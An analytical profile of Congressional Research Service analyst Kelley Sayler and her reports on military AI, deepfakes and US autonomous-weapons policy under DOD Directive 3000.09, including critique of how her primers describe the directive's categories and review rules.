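# Kelley M. Sayler and the Congressional Research Service's analysis of military AI

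## Who is Kelley Sayler, and what may a CRS analyst say?

Kelley M. Sayler is Specialist in Advanced Technology and Global Security at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that does research for members and committees of the US Congress. She writes about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator, and deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of photos, audio or video made with AI. She wrote or updates each of CRS's main public papers on these subjects.

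Anyone following military AI has good reason to read Sayler's reports. They are free and mostly short, and she revises them as laws and policies change. The lawmakers who set the budget and rules of the Department of Defense (DOD) get the same text. The reports contain no recommendations because CRS takes no position on policy. A reader who does not know this can mistake a balanced paragraph for indecision, or assume that silence about a policy means approval.

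Sayler was not bound by that rule in her earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense policy. According to her CNAS profile, *Kelley Sayler*, she was a fellow in its Defense Strategies and Assessments Program and worked on its Future of Warfare Initiative. Much of what she published there concerned drones. In *A World of Proliferated Drones*, Sayler (2015), then an associate fellow, described the main types of drone, what each allows its owner to do, and how their spread to other states, armed groups and private individuals would affect US forces.

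When Representative Marc Veasey of Texas introduced her at a hearing in January 2020, he said she had a master's degree from Baylor University and had served in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the staff of the head of DOD. The printed record of that hearing, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *AI, UAVs, Hypersonics, and Autonomous Systems* (2021), still gives her title as "analyst". She had become a specialist by April 2026, when she updated the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a short paper on DOD's dispute with an AI company.

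### How CRS works

Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts work only for Congress. CRS describes them as shared staff for all committees and members, who can call on them before a bill is drafted, during hearings and floor debate, and when Congress checks how an agency is carrying out a law. Analysts write reports on major issues, give seminars, testify, answer individual questions, and provide confidential memoranda and briefings to particular offices. Sayler's public papers come in three formats. A CRS report is a long study, an In Focus is a primer of two or three pages, and an Insight is a short note on a current event.

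The Congressional Research Service promises members that its employees will not discuss work for one office with another office, or with anyone outside CRS. Aftergood (2015), in *At CRS, Confidentiality is an End in Itself*, explained that this lets an office look into an unpopular idea, or test a new one, before committing itself in public. A senator who wants to ban autonomous weapons could ask CRS for the best case against a ban without any colleague hearing of it. Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the principle sound but complained that a new CRS policy had stretched it "to the point of absurdity". Sayler's published papers are therefore an incomplete record of what she has told Congress, and nobody outside can tell how much is missing.

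CRS reports were once hard for the public to get. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, argued in the R Street Institute's *Should Congressional Research Service reports be public?* that official publication would make access fairer. Private collectors already had many of the reports, and Kosar guessed that Aftergood alone might have three-quarters of them, but almost no ordinary Americans knew where to look. Congress required official publication in a 2018 spending law, Public Law 115-141. The CRS website now has every version published since that year, so readers can compare versions of a Sayler paper to see what she changed. In March 2025, the Library of Congress also made the reports and analysts' testimony searchable on Congress.gov, the main public website for legislation (Weber, 2025, *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*).

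The rule on recommendations applies across the agency. Before discussing federal grants for disaster recovery, Jaroscak (2026), in *Statement of Joseph V. Jaroscak*, told a House subcommittee that CRS "takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy" and that any arguments in the testimony were there to inform Congress, not to advocate. The rule is also old. The Congressional Research Service (2008), in a report about itself, listed objectivity, balance and nonpartisanship among the requirements on its analysts, along with confidentiality, timeliness and accuracy. Several layers of reviewers check each product for fairness before publication, so the wording of Sayler's papers is not hers alone.

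Neutrality is prudent for CRS as well as proper, because its clients in Congress belong to both parties and fund its work. As its director, Newlen (2024) had to present its budget request to a House subcommittee, in *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*. According to the standard disclaimer on its papers, CRS works "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress". But the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* reports that Bryan Steil, who chairs the House committee that oversees CRS, said its governing statute guarantees it "complete research independence". The two descriptions are compatible if Congress chooses the questions and leaves the answers to the analysts.

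In a paper, analysts usually follow the rule by writing conditional sentences. At the end of her 2026 Insight, Sayler wrote that if Congress decides more oversight is needed, it may write DOD's own rules on autonomous weapons into law or ask DOD for more notifications. It may also restrict funds if it finds the risk unacceptable. She did not rank these options or say whether Congress should want more oversight. But someone still has to choose which options to list, and all of these would tighten the constraints on DOD. A lawmaker who thought DOD had the stronger case in the dispute would find nothing there to propose.

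### The 2020 hearing

Sayler's testimony of January 22, 2020 is a useful test of how far the rule extends, because an analyst in a live hearing has no reviewers and little time to choose words carefully. She testified at the University of Texas at Arlington before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (the US Helsinki Commission), whose members come mostly from the House and Senate. The other witnesses were William Inboden, who directed a national security center at the University of Texas at Austin, and Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University and a former Army lawyer.

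Sayler's written statement was twelve pages long, with 72 footnotes. It covered AI, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the diplomats' name for weapons that select and attack targets on their own), hypersonic weapons, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and biotechnology. For each, she discussed the United States, Russia, China and the relevant international bodies in the same order. Much of the statement was factual, such as its report that DOD's unclassified spending on AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $927 million in fiscal 2020. She was very cautious about the effects on international security, which she wrote were difficult, if not impossible, to predict because they would depend on how fast each country advanced, how its forces adopted the technologies, how the technologies interacted, and what law and policy allowed.

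Veasey asked Sayler whether the United States was falling behind in hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can maneuver in flight. She replied that it depended on the measure. The United States was behind by date of deployment, since Russia said that it already had one in service, China would probably follow that year, and the United States was two or three years away. But the American weapons, unlike the Russian and Chinese ones, were not being designed to carry nuclear warheads. A conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target, so the American systems were harder to build and the programs were not directly comparable.

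She then described two views of the consequences without endorsing either. Some analysts feared that a country under attack would be unable to tell where such a maneuvering weapon was heading, and might escalate a conflict by mistake. Others expected deterrence to work as usual, and pointed out that an enemy could already get past US missile defenses by firing many missiles at once.

She again reported a "full range of opinion" on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The US government held that a ban would be premature, since such weapons might be more precise than others and so spare civilians. Opponents held that they would be inherently indiscriminate. She said much depended on how each country tested its weapons before using them. Inboden spoke next, agreed with everything she had said, and summarized it as "there are some upsides". He kept only the half of her answer that suited his argument.

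Representative Ron Wright then asked all three witnesses which of these technologies frightened them the most. Jenks named constant surveillance, and imagined swarms of tiny drones following people everywhere. Inboden, who had just spent some weeks in China, shared that fear and added a weapon wholly outside human control. He compared it to a 1980s Soviet project for a machine that would launch the country's missiles if an American strike had killed its leaders. Sayler did not name a technology, replying, "I would hesitate to say that any specific technology is inherently bad." She granted that many of them might raise serious concerns for human rights and ethics, but said that what mattered was how people used them and what rules they had in place, "and that's really a question of policy".

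Sayler's reply to Wright was neutral in refusing to rank dangers, but "it depends on how it is used" is a contested claim in the debate over autonomous weapons. Minutes earlier she had reported that some people consider these weapons *inherently* indiscriminate. People who hold that view believe the problem lies in the technology and that good rules of use cannot fix it. Her reply is closer to the US government's position than to theirs, though she may have meant only to avoid speculating.

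The other witnesses were free to recommend policy to Congress, and they did. Inboden wanted the United States to build up its own advanced weapons and negotiate from strength, as NATO had done over nuclear missiles in Europe after 1979, while pressing Russia on human rights. Jenks urged the government to end the "demonization of technology" in weapons and accused the campaigners for a ban of spreading "moral panic". When Representative Colin Allred asked how to keep autonomous weapons from spreading to rogue states, Jenks called for talks on export controls. Sayler explained why arms control would be hard. The same drone or missile can have semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes that differ only in software, so inspectors would have to read code that governments and companies keep secret. She added that this did not make arms control unfeasible. Her answer described an obstacle that any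 proposal, including Jenks's, would have to overcome, but it did not recommend a policy.

### The same author before CRS

Sayler can argue a case when her employer allows it. In May 2016, she and Paul Scharre, a CNAS colleague who later wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, published *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1* in Defense One. The Air Force planned to introduce the B-21, a long-range stealth bomber, with a crew and add an uncrewed option later. Sayler and Scharre called this delay "a grave mistake". They argued that without pilots who tire, the aircraft could stay up for days and wait near enemy territory for a target to appear. They expected the extra cost to be small because software could already handle difficult takeoffs and landings. They conceded that no software could take over all human decisions in combat, and proposed that pilots in accompanying aircraft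 keep command of the mission. They saw the Air Force's own culture as the largest obstacle and wrote that the service "must move beyond this reluctance".

Part of their case in the 2016 article rested on the missiles, especially road-mobile ones, and other defenses with which China and Russia hope to keep US forces out of whole regions. In 2020, Veasey's first question to Sayler was how hypersonic weapons or AI could help defeat such defenses. She began by saying that new technologies were only tools for a commander, who also needed trained forces and a plan for using them. DOD had published no such plan for hypersonic weapons, she said, so it was hard to judge their use in a war. In theory, they might hit mobile launchers, given the right sensors. The 2016 article mostly passed over the conditions she put first in 2020, but it was an opinion article written to persuade, not an answer to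 a congressman, and it discussed different weapons.

Readers gain a good deal from Sayler's later style. She tells supporters of a ban what the Pentagon would reply and opponents what the campaigners believe, without steering either toward a conclusion. But readers can't tell how much weight to give each view. She told Veasey that analysts disagree about hypersonic weapons, but not how many hold each view or who has the better evidence. Her footnotes help only sometimes. In her written statement, she cited a think-tank event and an Army budget document for the view that these weapons would strengthen deterrence, but gave no source for the view that they add little or nothing.

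The rule also leaves her to decide what counts as a fact. In the hearing record, she and Jenks disagreed about whether LAWS already existed, and none of the members followed up. Sayler testified that the United States was "not known" to be developing LAWS, and wrote that such weapons generally did not yet exist. Jenks, who said he was using much the same definition, told the members that such weapons "have been here" since the early 1980s. He meant mainly defensive systems with an autonomous mode, which shoot down missiles and aircraft or fire on attacking boats at close range. The two accounts seem consistent only if the word "lethal" excludes weapons of that kind, and Sayler did not make that distinction in her testimony.

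## What do the reports say about military AI and deepfakes?

Definitions are also a problem in Sayler's longest paper on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Daniel Hoadley, a US Air Force fellow at CRS, and Nathan Lucas, who managed a research section there, wrote the original (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), and Sayler later took over the updates. Her last known version (Congressional Research Service, 2020) is dated November 10, 2020 and runs to 39 pages. She inherited much of its evidence, and many footnotes cite conversations CRS had with officials and researchers in the autumn of 2017, before the first edition came out.

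### What counts as AI

Section 238 of the FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, told the Secretary of Defense to define AI by August 13, 2019. Fifteen months after the deadline, Sayler reported that the US government still had no official definition. The law did contain a working one, for the purposes of that section only. Under it, AI includes:

- a system that handles changing, unpredictable conditions with little human supervision, or that learns from data and improves;
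- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

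This definition is so broad that an ordinary spam filter qualifies under its fourth part. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, criticized the list and proposed a one-sentence definition based on information-processing techniques for goal-directed tasks. DOD's inspector general found in June 2020 that each military service used its own definition, and that people within one service sometimes used different ones. As a result, the services reported different kinds of projects to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that was supposed to coordinate them.

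Sayler kept the line about the missing definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a two-page guide to new military technologies. The line was still there in January 2026, according to the defense news site Army Recognition (2026). By then it needed qualifying, because Congress had defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans, and later executive orders had reused that wording. DOD also has its own description. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, quotes DOD in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) as calling AI the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence.

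AI spending is hard to count because AI is loosely defined. The best-known figure in the 2020 Congressional Research Service report is that DOD's unclassified investment in AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2021, with more than 600 active projects. The two amounts are not directly comparable. The first comes from a count by Govini, a data company. The second comes from DOD's budget request, so The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* was right to call it "proposed". The second amount also includes spending on autonomy, which probably explains much of the increase from the $927 million for fiscal 2020 that Sayler had given the Helsinki Commission in January.

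Sayler (2024), in *Emerging Military Technologies*, put DOD's AI spending at about $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024 and counted more than 685 AI projects. That spending figure is more than a quarter below hers for 2021, more likely because of a change in what counts as AI spending than because of a cut. She had warned of this counting problem in 2020. DOD's budget tables have no separate line for AI, so the money is spread across general research programs and larger weapons programs. She added that a separate line might only give false precision.

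### Uses and obstacles

Autonomous weapons take up little more than a page of the 2020 report, and most of the other uses it describes are less dramatic. Project Maven, which DOD set up in April 2017, applied image recognition to drone footage that analysts otherwise spent hours watching. It had a prototype in the field by December, and its software has identified insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. The Air Force was testing software that uses data from an aircraft's sensors to predict when a part will need replacing. The Army was saving about $100 million a year by having analysts study a tenth of its shipping requests, and it hoped that IBM's Watson software could study all of them.

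In cyber defense, ordinary tools look for known malicious code, which a hacker can disguise by changing a small part of it. A trained AI system can instead look for unusual activity across a whole network. DOD also wanted software that would merge reports from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace into one picture for commanders, and eventually suggest what to do. The services were also testing vehicles that needed less human control. Some analysts estimated that Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel for tracking submarines, would cost about $20,000 a day to run, compared with $700,000 for a destroyer. That comparison overstates the savings, since a destroyer does many other jobs.

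The Congressional Research Service report attributed DOD's difficulty adopting AI to a change in who develops new technology. The US government had directed the early development of nuclear technology, GPS and the internet, which then spread to business. With AI, companies lead and DOD adapts their products. Some products, such as aircraft maintenance software, transfer easily. Self-driving cars are harder to adapt because they rely on good maps and a GPS signal. A military vehicle may have neither and may have to drive off-road.

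DOD's buying process was slow too. A 2017 internal study found that a new system took an average of 91 months to get from the first analysis of alternatives to initial use, while commercial software teams delivered in six to nine months. When GAO asked 12 American companies why they chose not to do business with DOD, all 12 cited the complexity of the process. Companies also feared losing control of their intellectual property, and AI experts could earn more outside DOD. Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after its employees objected to the work. The Maven team also met resistance inside DOD, because the software disrupted established routines and did not always bring an obvious benefit.

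Findings from 2026 still support this part of the report. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, used autonomous drones as a case study and still found eight bottlenecks. GAO found in October 2026 that the office now in charge of DOD's AI had trouble with its workforce and with collaboration across the department.

### China and Russia

The 2020 Congressional Research Service report presented China as by far the closest competitor to the United States. China's 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth about $21.7 billion by 2020 and a world-leading position by 2030. Few barriers separated its companies, universities, armed forces and central government, so the state could steer research and take over civilian technology. Most analysts saw that as an advantage over the United States. Many also saw weaknesses: the funding was inefficient and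 often corrupt, experienced engineers were scarce, and China's research papers ranked only 34th in the world by citations. China had not fought a war for decades, so its forces lacked recent experience but were perhaps freer to invent new ways of fighting.

Russia lagged far behind both countries. It planned to robotize 30% of its military equipment by 2025, but its military spending fell by a fifth in 2017 and none of its AI startups ranked in the world's top 100. Other analysts replied that Russia had caused plenty of disruption online without ever leading in internet technology.

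These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and the worry about China has partly reversed. In 2020, the worry was that Chinese investors would gain access to American AI by buying stakes in the companies that made it. They had invested an estimated $1.3 billion in such companies between 2010 and 2017. By November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed a paper by another analyst on removing Chinese AI models from US federal agencies.

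### Strengths, failures and the effect on combat

According to the 2020 Congressional Research Service report, AI could take on military work that is dull, dangerous or dirty, such as clearing a route of bombs. Machines can also react faster than people and keep watch for longer. One cheap drone is no threat to an F-35 fighter, but a coordinated swarm might overwhelm it. If so, small countries and armed groups could take on stronger militaries. AI could also help the Defense Department use its data, since it had far more than it could handle. By one official's account, it operated over 11,000 drones, each recording more than three football seasons' worth of video a day.

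The same systems can fail in ways that no person would. In one experiment, researchers added a distortion, invisible to the human eye, to a photograph that a program had correctly identified as a panda. The program then identified it as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. The report gives this as an example of unpredictability, but the researchers caused the error deliberately, so it fits equally well with the report's examples of attacks. In one of those, researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a vehicle's image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Systems can also fail when they are used in a different setting from the one they were trained for. A program trained mostly on formal text such as Wikipedia articles could not interpret Twitter posts, and civilian software might do as badly in combat.

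Errors matter more when many machines run the same program, because every copy can fail at once in the same way, while people tend to make different mistakes at different times. An enemy who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them. Stolen software is also ready to use immediately, whereas someone who stole the plans for an F-35 would need years to build one.

The best-performing systems could not explain their results either. Researchers found that a program for finding curtains in pictures looked first for a bed, because most of the curtains in its training pictures hung in bedrooms. An operator who cannot see such reasoning may trust a system too much or too little, and military testers have no record of the reasoning to check before approving the system.

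The report wrongly gives 2010 as the year image-recognition programs overtook people. The winning program in that year's ImageNet contest, the standard test, got about 28% of pictures wrong, compared with about 5% for people. Programs didn't beat the human rate until 2015.

The Congressional Research Service report sorts analysts into three camps by how much they expect AI to change warfare. It also indicates roughly how large the camps are, which Sayler's 2020 answer on hypersonic weapons did not do. A small number of analysts expect little effect. They think that the safety problems may be impossible to solve, that current methods may reach their limit within ten years, or that military bureaucracies will resist AI in peacetime. Most expect at least an evolutionary change, with faster weapons and better intelligence but people still in charge. They also expect any advantage to fade once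 rivals have the same tools, which is likely when the tools come from the commercial market.

The remaining camp, "a sizeable contingent", expects AI to revolutionize warfare. It predicts that machines will gather and use information so much faster than people that they take over planning and action on the battlefield, while humans keep the strategic decisions. Large numbers of cheap weapons would replace a few expensive ones. The danger is that combat becomes too fast for human judgment. Each side would have a reason to strike first, and two unpredictable systems operating close together might start a fight that nobody ordered.

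The report introduced these views by stating that AI "has not yet entered the combat arena in a serious way". That seemed inconsistent with its own account of Maven, and it is no longer true. Steckler describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones as reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. US officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the start of the war with Iran (Good Morning America, 2026).

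The forecast about AI itself is even more out of date. In 2020, experts generally agreed that AI with human-level ability across a range of tasks was many decades away, and all existing systems counted as "narrow". In 2024, Sayler still wrote that general AI did not exist and might never exist. She defined it as AI able to do a broad range of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. Large language models already fit that definition, since they write, translate and program without separate training for each. LawAI reports that the FY2026 NDAA orders DOD to set up a committee to prepare for general AI.

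In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) left *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* off its selected list of AI papers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it did so again in November 2026. The omission doesn't prove that CRS has withdrawn the report, but it is a reason not to assume the report is current. *Emerging Military Technologies*, which remains on the list, covers AI in a few pages alongside lasers, hypersonic weapons, biotechnology and other fields. In the 2024 version, Sayler kept the panda example and the warnings about bias, but said more plainly that a biased system with lethal effects could misidentify someone and kill a civilian.

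### Who runs AI at the Pentagon

DOD has changed its central AI office's reporting line twice since 2018. It first put the JAIC under its Chief Information Officer. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, created the JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to her. On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Sayler covered the move in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service Insight that she updated that December.

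In his memo, Feinberg justified the move as a way to work faster, with one official overseeing AI from research to use in the field. Supporters predicted "a powerful innovation engine". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, thought that moving an office away from the top signals to everyone in the department, "This isn't a priority." Sayler quoted both sides but also called the move "an effective demotion" herself. The CDAO does rank lower now, with an extra official between it and the deputy secretary, but her phrase still favors Shanahan's reading because the two sides disagree about whether rank matters here.

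Sayler writes that Congress could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect DOD's use of AI, or require a particular one. She cites the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DOD, as a precedent. Officials had reportedly said that reporting to the research chief "impeded its influence", and in the FY2024 NDAA Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

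GAO separately found that the research chief's office has no legal power to certify the services' budgets, which limits its ability to make them follow department-wide priorities. This gives the doubters some support, because an AI office that needs the Army and Navy to spend differently may gain little from its new superior. The AI office remains visible, however. When Michael (2026), the research chief, testified to a House subcommittee in May, the CDAO, Cameron Stanley, appeared beside him.

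### Deepfakes

Sayler wrote the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* with Laurie Harris, a CRS analyst in science and technology policy. CRS first issued this short primer in October 2019, and the last known version dates from April 17, 2023. It explains deepfakes mainly through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator makes counterfeit photos, recordings or video that imitate a set of real ones, and the discriminator tries to identify the counterfeits. After each round, the generator adjusts and its counterfeits become more realistic. This may continue for thousands or millions of rounds, until the discriminator can no longer tell counterfeit from real.

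Most leading image and video generators now use another method, called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, usually guided by a written description. Diffusion tools such as Stable Diffusion had been public since 2022, so the primer's description of the method was already out of date when Sayler and Harris last updated it. But they were still right on the more important point that free software and cheap rented computing power let even unskilled people make convincing fakes.

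They warned that a hostile state could try to sway an election with a false video of a politician, or win recruits for terrorists with one of American troops committing war crimes. They also warned that blackmailers could use deepfakes against people with access to secrets. Foreign intelligence officers had already used fake portraits on social media accounts when trying to recruit sources. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

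The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney describe a subtler threat, the "Liar's Dividend," in which a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist. Doubt can do harm even when nobody knows whether a recording is real. Opponents of President Ali Bongo of Gabon called a video meant to show his good health a deepfake, and later used it to help justify an attempted coup. Outside experts could not determine whether the video was authentic.

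The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has run two programs to detect deepfakes. Media Forensics, which ended in fiscal 2021, looked for faulty pixels, scenes that broke the laws of physics, and conflicts with other sources of information. Its successor, Semantic Forensics, looks for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings. It also aims to identify where a fake came from and whether it is malicious, and to pass suspicious cases to a human. DARPA requested $18 million for the program for fiscal 2024. Some analysts cited by CRS warn that forgers can study what any such tool catches and correct it.

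The deepfake laws described in the 2023 Congressional Research Service primer supported research and assessment but did not ban anything. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act directed two federal science agencies to support research on deepfakes and on standards for detecting them. The act also covers other technologies for making or altering content, so it still applies after the shift from generative adversarial networks to diffusion models. Section 589F of the FY2021 NDAA required an intelligence assessment of the threat deepfakes posed to service members and their families.

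Some analysts wanted platforms to go further and make users label edited content or state when and where a recording was made. Others replied that such rules would burden the platforms and might violate the First Amendment, which protects satire and art as well as news. They thought existing law was enough and preferred to educate the public. Sayler and Harris did not take a side. Congress has since passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it does not require general labeling.

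Deepfakes have become a security problem, as the primer warned, but not quite in the form it stressed. The Washington Times (2025), summarizing Associated Press reporting, described fakes that impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles in attempts to reach foreign ministers, senators and governors. Because these fakes were aimed at particular people, a labeling rule for social media would have done little to stop them. Congress has also become concerned about fraud against ordinary people, which the primer does not discuss. Ferraro (2026), a lawyer and former homeland security official, testified in July at a Senate hearing on the use of deepfakes and chatbots to cheat older Americans.

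## What does US policy on autonomous weapons allow?

US policy allows DOD to develop and use weapons that choose their own targets, as long as the right officials approve them. The rules are in DOD Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Sayler explains the directive in a two-page primer, *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11150), which CRS first published in March 2019.

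US policy does not prohibit LAWS or require a person to control them by hand, according to the March 26, 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service primer, in which Sayler corrects news reports on both points. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Sayler explains that the phrase means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

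Sayler is right on both points. The Department of Defense (DOD) directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not ban any category of weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) reads the directive as not currently authorizing any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This is compatible with the lack of a ban, because DOD may not field such a weapon until senior officials approve it, and the directive does not stop them from approving it.

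### The categories

Sayler describes three categories, which depend on what the operator does and not on how advanced the technology is:

- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention ("human out of the loop").
- A human-supervised weapon does the same, but an operator can watch and halt it ("human on the loop").
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected ("human in the loop"). Many guided missiles belong here.

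Sayler's account departs from the directive in a few places. She writes that the directive defines "LAWS", but its policy and definitions never use that term. They define an "autonomous weapon system", which need not be lethal. She also quotes the definition as referring to "a human operator", but the directive's wording is "an operator". The added word doesn't change the meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, points out.

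The more serious problem is that Sayler contrasts LAWS with human-supervised weapons, while the directive treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. This explains most of her disagreement with Chris Jenks at the 2020 hearing, where he said that autonomous weapons had been in service since the 1980s. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, cite two such weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*: the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

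Both fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon when an operator supervises them, so Jenks was right about the directive's category. Sayler's statement that LAWS are "not yet in widespread development" is plausible only for a narrower group that excludes such defenses. A reader who relies on the primer for the directive's definition could easily conclude that the US military has hardly any autonomous weapons.

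Sayler correctly reports that the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has become the most important because it exempts software that recommends targets to commanders.

### Testing and approval

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must show in realistic tests that they work as expected against an enemy trying to defeat them, and that they finish an attack within the time and area their commander intended. If a weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The directive also requires DOD to minimize failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Sayler leaves out that definition, which makes the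 requirement look stricter than it is.

Sayler also overstates the rule on retesting when she writes that any change to a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, would send it through testing and evaluation again. Under the directive, changes made after the first operational tests need "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features still work. DOD's director of operational testing decides how to test each new operating state, and some changes "may" require a new test of the whole system. An updated weapon could therefore get a fairly limited check, partly with automated tools.

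Some weapons need two further approvals from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI officials and others advises them.

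Sayler names these officials correctly but doesn't explain which "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" need the review. The directive exempts weapons with only semi-autonomous modes. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones, as long as they fire only at equipment. A Patriot battery shooting down missiles aimed at a base would be exempt. So are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The top-level review is mostly for weapons that attack, or that aim at people, without an operator choosing the targets.

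The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2019 version of the Congressional Research Service primer quoted an exception in the older directive, which said the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 directive has no such exception, and Sayler dropped the quotation without noting the change. The waiver covers the legal review on the senior officials' checklist, but the change may matter less than it first appears, because another section requires the military services to arrange legal reviews of their weapons. The waiver does not extend to that section or to the testing rules.

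### An invented example

For example, a munition might fly to a valley, circle for up to an hour while scanning for radar signals, and dive at the source of one.

The directive classifies homing munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics make it as likely as possible that they will encounter only what the operator selected. This applies, for example, when an operator has identified a particular air defense battery and launches the munition when no other radar is likely to be within range of its sensor. If the munition has no other mode, it does not need the senior review.

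Now suppose the operator knows only that enemy radars are somewhere in the valley, and sets the munition to attack any radar of a certain model. Under the directive, a type of target is not a "specific target group", so the weapon is autonomous. A video link and an abort button would make it human-supervised, but it would still need the senior review because it is used to attack rather than defend.

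Before development, the three officials would have to verify that the design keeps the munition within its assigned valley and hour and accounts for risks to non-targets, such as a civilian airport's radar. They would also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they would want evidence that operators understood the controls, that the tests had gone well, that programmers could quickly correct bad behavior, and that lawyers had finished their review. If the Air Force later added missile launchers to the target list, the munition would probably need both approvals again, because the directive requires them when the intended targets differ substantially.

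The hardware is the same in both uses. In the second, the human judgment consists of choosing the valley, the hour and the radar model, and no person picks the specific radar that the munition hits. Some real weapons are close to this line. Tan describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that seeks out radars, as arguably autonomous.

### Does the United States have such weapons?

Sayler's answer has become less definite with time. The table compares five versions of the primer.

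| Version | Does the United States have LAWS? | Is it developing them? | Has any weapon gone through the senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | No | No | No |
| November 2022 | No | Not known to be | None known |
| May 2023 | No | No statement | No statement |
| January 2025 | Not known to | No statement | No statement |
| March 2026 | Officials have not publicly confirmed either way | Officials have not publicly confirmed either way | No statement |

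In 2019, Sayler reasoned that no weapon had gone through the review because the United States was not developing any LAWS. By November 2022, the Congressional Research Service had limited both claims to what was "known". The May 2023 version, the first of these to describe the rewritten directive, omitted both claims.

DOD has given Sayler little information to analyze. In its review of the new directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a DOD official at a January 2023 briefing for campaigners would not say whether any weapon had gone through the old process, and could not comment "on individual weapons systems". In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described DOD as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

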